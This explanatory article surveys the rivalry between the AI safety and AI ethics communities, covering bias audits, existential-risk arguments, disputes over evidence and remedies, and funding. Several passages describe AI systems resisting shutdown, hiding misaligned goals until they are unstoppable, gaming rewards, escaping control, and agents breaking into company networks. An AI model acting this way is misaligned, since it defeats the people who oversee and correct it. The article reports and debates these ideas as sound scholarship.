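# The divide between the AI safety and AI ethics communities, 2018 to 2023

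## Who were the AI safety and AI ethics communities?

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers, engineers and campaigners who study what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). People in AI safety worry mainly about losing control of advanced AI and about catastrophic accidents or misuse. People in AI ethics work mainly on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and misinformation. Between 2018 and 2023 the two competed for research money, press coverage, influence over governments and standing inside technology companies.

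Outsiders could easily miss the difference between the two communities. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that only months earlier he had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant nearly the same thing, and joked that the two communities despised each other. Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and finds more truth in the joke than he would like. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, distinguishes the fields by emphasis. In his account, AI safety centres on existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, while AI ethics centres on present harms to identifiable people, such as those from biased systems, deepfakes and the loss of privacy.

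### AI safety: from *Superintelligence* to the labs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out many of the founding ideas of AI safety in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Häggström reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such a machine would have reason to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from alteration, whatever that goal was. Together, these theses suggest that a machine with slightly wrong goals might resist being switched off, and might hide the mismatch until people could no longer stop it. The proposed remedy is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend.

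None of this gave an engineer an experiment to run. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied a list of them. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI and two at universities. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend, and illustrated five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

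- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It cannot ask the staff about every object it might throw away, so it has to tell a stray phone from a sweet wrapper with little guidance.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with mopping strategies and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
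- **Distributional shift.** It learned on a factory floor and brings the harsh chemicals to an office.

The method was to state a concern mathematically and then look for cases where the formulation failed. To limit a robot's side effects, for example, a designer could penalise the distance d(s, s₀) between the present state of the room and its starting state, but the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This also fails in some cases, because doing nothing is hardly passive for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

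Amodei and colleagues distinguished their work from that of Bostrom's circle, which they placed in a "futurist community" that included the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They called that community's work more philosophical than their own and thought extreme scenarios unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents. By contrast, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, present the five problems as operational versions of the philosophers' concerns and connect side effects to the paperclip machine. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses a narrower definition of AI safety, as a field focused on long-term risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person). It names *Concrete Problems* as the field's landmark paper, although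 most of that paper concerns ordinary machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller attribute much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to wherever it estimates they do the most good. The movement became a main source of AI safety funding. Longtermism, a view associated with it, holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe it more loosely as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive today. Equal weight makes preventing extinction the top priority only when combined with large estimates of the future population. If a trillion people may yet live, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation. Anyone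 who accepts both the equal weight and the estimates will find it hard to rank a biased credit score above a small chance of catastrophe.

Academics and non-profit institutes did much of the early work on AI safety, but AI companies later took up the same problems and became employers of safety researchers. Häggström, writing in 2024, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as labs that wanted to solve alignment, and notes that persuasion was one of four main categories in OpenAI's programme for monitoring dangerous capabilities. AI safety researchers published at general machine learning conferences and argued at length on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

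### AI ethics: from COMPAS to FAT*

AI ethics had its own landmark on 23 May 2016, when ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

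Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp disputed ProPublica's investigation in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. In ProPublica's own tables, when COMPAS rated someone as higher risk, the prediction came true for 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants, so the rating meant much the same thing for both groups. But overall, about 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. When rearrest rates differ, an imperfect score cannot give both groups equally reliable high ratings, the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of misses. Someone has to decide, on grounds other than statistics, which kind of error matters most.

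Two years later Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, applied a similar audit to commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Existing test sets were useless for the purpose, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of another. So they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist provided the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point medical scale. They then tested three products from the outside, with no information about the training data. The error rates were:

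| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent. Worse photographs from the African parliaments could have explained the errors, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which matched the European ones in resolution and covered a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in that group were on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies they audited.

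*Gender Shades* appeared in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then known as FAT* and now as FAccT. The conference was held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, and the organisers expected more than 450 people (ACM FAccT, 2018). The asterisk was a wildcard, because the conference brought together several specialist workshops. One of them, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, had met in 2014 to discuss automated decisions in areas such as employment, health care and policing. Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists all took part in the new conference. *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, an attendee's account, notes that many of the committee chairs were law professors. The community also had a second venue, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES).

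The AI Now Institute, also at New York University, employed researchers who worked full time on the social side of AI. Two of them, Raji and Dobbe (2024), compared the safety agenda with real accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They draw on cases from 2020 and earlier, including the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 while the safety driver was looking at a phone. On a purely technical reading, the designers had failed to plan for an absent supervisor. But federal investigators found that Uber's managers could review drivers' behaviour and rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe argue that a taxonomy built around the designer's intentions misses failures like this, because the cause lay in how an organisation treated a safeguard it already had.

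### One hiring model, two inspections

A hypothetical company trains a model on ten years of its own hiring decisions and uses it to rank new applicants. The questions below follow from the two communities' published work.

An AI ethics researcher would first ask what share of the applicants who could do the job the model ranks too low for an interview, and how that share differs between groups such as black women and white men. Testing for sex and race separately could hide such a difference, as *Gender Shades* showed. She would then look beyond the software and ask whether past applicants agreed to this use of their data, whether rejected candidates can see the reasons and contest them, and whether the company should be ranking people this way at all. If its managers spent a decade preferring men, a model that copies their decisions perfectly will discriminate even though it has no technical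 fault.

An AI safety researcher would start with the objective. The company wants good employees, but the model learned to predict what managers approved of. Job performance is hard to observe, since a new hire's becomes clear only after months and a rejected applicant's never does, which makes this a problem of scalable oversight. If the company retrains the model on which CVs recruiters click, the model may learn to find CVs that attract clicks instead of good applicants, which is an example of reward hacking. If the company opens an office in another country, the researcher would want to know whether the model's confidence drops on CVs with unfamiliar qualifications.

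Both researchers would find the managers' old preference for men, but one would report it as discrimination and the other as a misspecified objective. Bristow and colleagues consider it a euphemism to call a biased decision about somebody's job prospects a mere "misalignment". The two researchers would probably also disagree about how much time the case deserved. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give recommendations to people typically have relatively limited potential for harm, and saw more danger in machines that act on the world directly. The hiring model only gives recommendations, as COMPAS did.

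### Why 2018 to 2023

Both communities had roots before 2018, and AI safety already had a technical agenda. In 2018, AI ethics gained its own peer-reviewed conference and, in *Gender Shades*, a result that was easy to grasp from a single table. Signs of strain between the communities soon appeared. By January 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had published an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on bridging "near- and long-term concerns".

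The dispute became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. A second open letter, on the risk of extinction, came out that spring, and Häggström describes a surge of similar complaints after both letters. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, then became a third party to the argument, so the division into two sides fits the years after 2023 less well.

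| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| May 2016 | ProPublica publishes its COMPAS investigation |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
| February 2018 | The first FAT* conference meets; *Gender Shades* appears in its proceedings |
| January 2019 | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh publish on bridging the two sets of concerns |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
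| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a pause |
| June 2023 | A *Nature* editorial urges people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" |

### How well the labels fit

Bristow and colleagues call the division a "false binary" and object to nearly all the terms used to describe it. They argue that longtermism is a position in ethics, and that biased policing software is a safety issue for the people whom the police stop. "Near term" can sound belittling, though bias will persist for a long time, and "long term" is misleading if the control problem causes serious harm within a decade. Häggström also wants to drop "near term" and "long term". Bristow and colleagues also list questions that concern both groups, such as whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic and whether openly released models pose a significant risk.

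Many people held both concerns. Amodei and colleagues wrote the paper that set AI safety's agenda, and in its introduction they declared strong support for work on fairness and privacy. Häggström has tried to work in both fields.

Still, Bristow and colleagues acknowledge differences between the communities. They think one of the root disagreements is over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI. AI safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if development continues, while AI ethics researchers regard the prospect as negligible for the foreseeable future. They also contrast a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future people, with a concern for whoever bears the heaviest burdens now. They argue from examples and don't count how many people fit neither stereotype. Roytburg and Miller come closer to a count by sorting conference authors from 2020 to 2025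 by the safety and ethics keywords in their papers. About half of those with two or more papers had used both vocabularies. The threshold was low, since a single keyword from the other side made an author "mixed", but the result suggests that the names suit conferences, funders and company teams better than individual researchers.

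## What did the two communities disagree about?

In August 2022, Vox reported that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety did not get along. By its account, AI ethics researchers thought AI safety researchers obsessed over future problems that might never arise and often didn't know what the present problems were. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic with close ties to AI safety, had just conceded part of this, writing that some people who worked on long-term policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider the immediate problems" of AI in use.

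Many people in AI safety thought much of the ethics work at leading labs was "glorified public relations" and did nothing to change the direction of AI development. Many also made the same criticism of other safety researchers, whose work helped companies build more powerful systems.

Bristow and colleagues collected examples of harsh criticism from both sides. Critics of AI safety called its concerns a fetish and a pseudo-religion. People in AI safety dismissed the other side's concerns as "pet issues" and worried that working only on bias was like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

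The two communities disagreed about at least five questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how much future people matter, what counts as evidence, whether the remedy is technical or political, and whose interests each agenda serves. A person can side with AI safety on one question and AI ethics on another. For example, someone who expects an AI takeover may trust legislation more than alignment research.

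### How likely is a catastrophe, and how soon?

Häggström bases the case for existential risk on three claims: that a machine far better than people at the skills needed to take over the world is possible, that someone could build one fairly soon, and that it may have goals that conflict with human welfare unless its designers take great care.

Häggström argues that such a machine is possible because evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best possible brain. He relies on forecasts for the timing. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, and by 2024 many estimates had dropped below ten years. He bases the claim about goals on Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. He also answers the objection that a program that only writes text can't do physical harm, arguing that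 it could persuade people to act for it.

Häggström complains that AI ethics researchers rarely explain where this argument goes wrong. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", which doesn't explain the error. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute did give a reason. She doubted that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Häggström replies to a similar objection by arguing that a machine could understand a value without sharing it. This shows that indifference is possible, but not how often training would produce it.

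Alex Hanna, a research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender criticized the technology itself in a 2024 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to enormous Magic 8 Balls, and said the models produce fluent text without understanding it or reasoning. If they were right, making language models larger would not bring anyone closer to building the machine in Häggström's argument.

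Other critics accept that a dangerous machine is possible but expect people to stop it in time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Its first premise is that people can decline to build a superintelligence. The others are that if people do build one, they can keep it away from weapons and switch it off, and it will depend on them for energy and chips until the whole economy is automated.

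Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and copy itself to other networks before anyone tried to shut it down. They consider not building such a system more promising, but that requires developers to recognise the danger beforehand and competitors to agree to stop. The institute proposed a pause in 2023, but no frontier lab joined it.

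Their reply on the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which already includes the ability to outwit people at nearly everything. It applies much less to a system only as capable as a skilled professional, which its operators might well catch and shut down.

### How much do future people count?

If there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 80 million. At a 0.001 percent chance, it is 80,000. These figures are averages over possible outcomes. Nobody dies in nearly all of those outcomes, and everyone dies in the rest. Neither figure includes future people.

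A large expected loss doesn't yet justify spending money on it. A funder also has to know whether money can reduce the danger (tractability) and whether others have already paid for the most useful work (neglectedness). Take an invented research programme that costs $1 billion and removes one-hundredth of the risk, whatever the risk is:

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the programme | Cost per life saved |
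|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.1% | 8,000,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 800 | $1,250,000 |

The programme saves nobody if it fails to reduce the risk, however many lives are at stake. If earlier programmes have done the easy work, the next billion dollars may remove only a thousandth of the risk, which would raise every cost in the last column tenfold. The probability matters just as much. The programme looks like a bargain in the top row, but in the bottom row most funders could find a better use for the money.

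Counting future people changes the bottom row. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the same programme saves 100,000 lives in expectation at a 0.001 percent risk, for about $10,000 each. Someone who believes the risk is 1 percent can therefore justify the spending without longtermism, though someone who believes it is 0.001 percent probably cannot. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument but is no longer keen to use it in public. He thinks it is simpler to tell people that they and their families could die within years.

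Critics object to the probability used in this calculation. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that takes long-term risks seriously and agrees that future individuals matter. But anyone can check the frequency of heads by tossing a coin repeatedly, whereas a survey of AI scientists collects personal judgements about something that has never happened. Multiplying such a judgement by billions or trillions of people makes the result look measured when it is based on a guess.

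Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model, though they admit that this needs empirical study. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weak democracies might fail to cooperate against later threats. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI and say that longtermists pay it far less attention. They also object on moral grounds that even if the probability were exact, a benefit to some people couldn't simply cancel a violation of other people's basic rights.

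The philosopher Huw Price defends working with rough probabilities. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them the day before the launch. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without having flown enough shuttle missions to measure the risk.

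Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude benchmark for AI. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of losing everyone comes to 800 expected deaths. So he thinks those who want to set the risk aside bear the burden of proof.

Price also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which says that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This avoids the paradox, but it relies on the kind of expert judgement that Loi and colleagues distrust. Price acknowledges that the shuttle engineers also had the advantage of having designed the part they were worried about.

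In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan says critics make too much of longtermism, because nobody reshapes a life around a one-in-a-billion chance and people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon. Brennan adds that a consistent longtermist should care more about climate change than other people do, since the philosopher Toby Ord gives it a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more dangerous, so Brennan sees the dispute as one about facts. I think that's right for anyone who puts the risk at 1 percent, but not for the bottom row of the table, where the moral premise makes a hundredfold difference.

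### What counts as evidence?

Hanna and Bender start from harms that people already suffer: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. They want policy to be based on research into such cases and call much of the research behind the warnings "junk science". One of their examples is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find intelligence in GPT-4's output. Another is OpenAI's claim that its systems can solve problems absent from their training data, which outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't disclose the data.

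The complaint about secrecy is strong, and a safety researcher could share it. But requiring documented harm is risky when the harm would be final. Swoboda and colleagues point out that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. Häggström adds that a system with hidden goals would behave well under testing, so a clean record would not be reassuring. Häggström's argument should also make its supporters uneasy, because if bad behaviour confirms the danger and good behaviour could be deception, it's hard to say what result would count against the theory.

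Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the difficulty of testing AGI is a reason not to build it, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers can test a system built for a particular task, because the task determines what the system should and shouldn't do. Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can write an adequate test for a system that is supposed to do everything, so researchers should build well-defined systems instead. Many safety researchers would accept the premise but treat it as a reason to invent better tests.

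By 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, had broken into the computer systems of real companies, and both sides had to explain this new kind of event. The comparison with a Magic 8 Ball now looks badly dated, because breaking into a network requires choosing each step based on the result of the last one. The break-ins were also clearly damage done by a machine without a robot body.

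On Häggström's premises, a break-in that nobody ordered would support the claim about goals, since the agents would have pursued an objective by means their designers didn't intend. Researchers who follow Raji and Dobbe's approach would begin with the company, asking who gave the agents network access, who was supposed to be watching, and why the safeguards failed. Both explanations can be true of the same break-in, because agents may do something nobody intended and succeed because a company was careless.

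So it is no longer reasonable to call harm by autonomous AI purely hypothetical. The larger claim, that such systems will permanently escape human control, is still disputed. A break-in shows that an agent can get past one company's defences. To learn whether the agent has lasting goals of its own, investigators would need to know what people had told it to do, whether it could tell that the target was real, and how it behaved when someone tried to stop it.

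### Is the remedy technical or political?

Besides the Uber crash, Raji and Dobbe examined the death of a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when the car's Autopilot failed to tell the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, a property AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but he did nothing. The override worked, though the company had built it for a driver who was paying attention. Federal investigators found that this driver had relied too much on the automation and hadn't understood its limits, and that the car checked his attention poorly.

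Raji and Dobbe's example of a negative side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private records, and a class action followed. They argue that a company, unlike the designer of the vase-breaking robot, may know about the damage and go ahead because other people bear it. They also point to harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as poorly paid annotators labelling disturbing material.

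Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson as their example for scalable oversight. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on Watson over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson was trained on medical guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 a new cancer drug won approval based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the project ended, no doctor had trusted Watson enough to use it on patients. IBM had more success in genomics, where the data suited machine learning, and Raji and Dobbe conclude that some tasks are a bad fit for machine learning.

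The few hand-picked cases show that a technical safeguard can work as designed and still fail to protect anyone, but they can't show how often accidents have organisational causes. Later work extends the criticism. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) objects that safety criteria stay vague as long as researchers treat them as a matter of technical design, operating conditions or user experience. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on past disasters to recommend senior safety posts, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong.

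Loi and colleagues argue that talk of aligning a coming superintelligence treats its arrival as settled, when whether to build it is a political choice. AlgorithmWatch prefers to develop assessments of AI's effects on fundamental rights and to investigate particular uses. During regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, for example, it found that chatbot safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates.

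The safety side's best reply is that a law can't make a company do what nobody knows how to do. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote about ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released it. Users had already got the chatbot to produce racist slurs and instructions for making methamphetamine, both of which OpenAI wanted to prevent but couldn't. Alexander concluded that people who wanted less racist AI and people who feared being killed by it faced the same obstacle, because the leading companies did not know how to control their systems.

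Swoboda and colleagues examine a more ambitious version of the political case, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI becomes an existential risk only through human failings such as recklessness, poor regulation or malice. It concludes that because society has good reason to tackle those failings anyway, there is little need to devote many resources to AI takeover scenarios. They reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They add that a defender can blame any accident on human failing by tracing the decisions back far enough, but then the argument no longer helps identify what to fix.

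The two communities divided less neatly over technical and political remedies than the stereotypes suggest. For years people in AI safety avoided talk of slowing AI down, partly because they feared looking like Luddites, according to Häggström. Around 2022 they began to discuss political remedies such as a pause, and many came to think that alignment research alone would not be enough.

### Whose interests does each agenda serve?

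People in AI safety charged that corporate ethics work was public relations, and some of the best evidence for this came from people in AI ethics. Whittaker joked in July 2020 that she had an AI ethics joke, but that PR, legal and "our partners in the Department of Defense" had to approve it first. Vox reported that many ethics researchers wanted to do more but worked in corporate cultures that didn't take them seriously. It also cited surveys in which most AI ethics experts did not expect leading companies to put moral and social concerns first. This evidence counts against the employers, but it doesn't show that the research was bad, and it has little bearing on people who audited the companies from outside.

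AI ethics researchers had a similar suspicion about existential risk. Bristow and colleagues list several ways companies gain from talking about it. A product that could end the world sounds impressive to investors and recruits. Executives become the experts whom governments consult. A company can also support regulation of future systems while avoiding rules about copyright, surveillance or pay. Loi and colleagues argue that businesses can discuss extinction comfortably because their profits continue as long as AI remains controllable, and would no longer matter if it didn't.

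Swoboda and colleagues test the claim that follows from this, which they call the Distraction Argument. In their reconstruction, discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies frame public debate around the future.
- It leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

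For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both that growth and the growth in worry. On legislation, they cite California, where in September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

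They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but allow that some trade-offs may exist. A single example such as Newsom's veto can refute the claim that politicians always follow the talk of extinction, but refuting the claim that they often do requires measurements of attention and money.

The companies' conduct only partly fits the suspicion that existential risk is a marketing device. Häggström notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept racing ahead. Signing committed them to little, and their labs did not join the pause, which would have been a much larger sacrifice. But the people who believed in existential risk most demanded a halt to the product, which would be odd if the risk were merely marketing.

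Häggström also expected the two camps to accuse each other equally, but found that calls for the other side to step back from public attention came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Safety researchers who spoke to him almost never objected to the work of AI ethicists. These are one participant's impressions, and a less flattering explanation for the asymmetry is that a community has little reason to complain about how attention is divided if it believes it is getting the larger share.

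Gebru and Torres made the most sweeping attack on the interests and ideas behind AI safety. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope that new kinds of minds will spread through space, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence. Rationalists, a community founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to improve human reasoning. The other two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

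As Jaiswal summarises it, the paper traces these movements through transhumanism to the Anglo-American eugenicists of the twentieth century. Gebru and Torres say the movements share members, visions of paradise and apocalypse, and a preoccupation with IQ. They quote discriminatory statements by leading figures and name billionaires who have funded the movements. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even if many people working on it hold none of them. They say the language of safety lets companies pose as humanity's protectors while they build unsafe products and avoid responsibility for present harms.

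Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky thinks AGI would wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history. Yet they share assumptions that most people would find strange. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks much of what alarms Torres is ordinary moral philosophy, which is full of repugnant thought experiments that almost nobody acts on.

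Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and shows that they quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, misleadingly. Hinton had called superhuman AI a more serious threat than bias, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but Gebru and Torres left out the quoted clause. Häggström concedes, however, that the lab leaders' behaviour lends some support to Torres's view that safety advocates and accelerationists are closely related.

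An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true, so the history of eugenics has no bearing on whether an advanced AI would escape control. It is more relevant to whose vision of a good future the AGI companies are pursuing, and who was left out when they chose it. The argument about testing doesn't depend on that history, and it leads to an unexpected similarity between Torres's position and Yudkowsky's. Torres, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, while Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause.

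## How much money did each community receive, and from whom?

In 2023 the two largest philanthropic funders of AI safety together gave the field about $76 million. A comparable figure for AI ethics is hard to calculate because its money came from government agencies, technology companies, dozens of foundations, and universities that paid professors' salaries. Known grants show that the most prominent independent AI ethics organisations ran on far less money than some leading AI safety organisations. Whether AI ethics as a whole received less than AI safety depends on which work is counted as AI ethics.

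### Who paid for AI safety?

AI safety was a very small field in 2017, with spending of about $9 million according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement. By 2019 effective altruist donors were spending about $40 million, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity from the same movement. Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020.

Much of this money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. By the end of 2024, about 12 percent of its $2.8 billion in grants, or about $336 million, had gone to AI safety, including alignment research and policy fellowships. It gave about $46 million of that in 2023.

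The Survival and Flourishing Fund came second, with about $30 million for AI safety in 2023. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million, mostly in small grants to individuals and new projects. Open Philanthropy also gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million that year, so adding the three funders' totals counts some money twice.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August the fund had awarded about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many of the donations made after 11 August, and some earlier awards may never have reached their recipients.

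Cryptocurrency also produced the largest gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as an internet joke. They were worth $665 million at market prices, but selling that many would normally drive the price down, so Buterin expected the institute to raise only $10 million to $25 million. It raised roughly $500 million, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (2026).

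That one gift exceeded everything Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by the end of 2024. Annual counts usually leave it out because the institute could spread the money over many years. If the institute paid out a tenth of the gift each year, it would spend $50 million annually, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023.

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research seem to have fallen just as existential risk became front-page news. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* puts them at $62.1 million in 2022 and $43.4 million in 2023, excluding grants for evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Large grants covering several years make these totals vary from year to year, so the drop may be a poor measure of what researchers had to spend.

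### Who paid for AI ethics?

Universities received some of the largest gifts. Between 2017 and 2022 donors gave $26 million to the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which the MIT Media Lab ran with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). The donors were LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the Knight and Hewlett foundations, and Luminate, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group. In May 2023 Knight announced $30 million for a new institute of ethical technology at Georgetown University.

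Independent organisations worked with much smaller sums. The Ford and MacArthur foundations supported three in particular:

- the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against harmful uses of AI
- AI for the People, a non-profit that works on racial bias in technology
- the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru launched in December 2021, a year after her departure from Google

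Between 2019 and 2023 the two foundations made at least eleven grants to these organisations, worth about $6.8 million in total. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $6.9 million to a single research group, Epoch, which studies trends in machine learning and forecasts the development of advanced AI.

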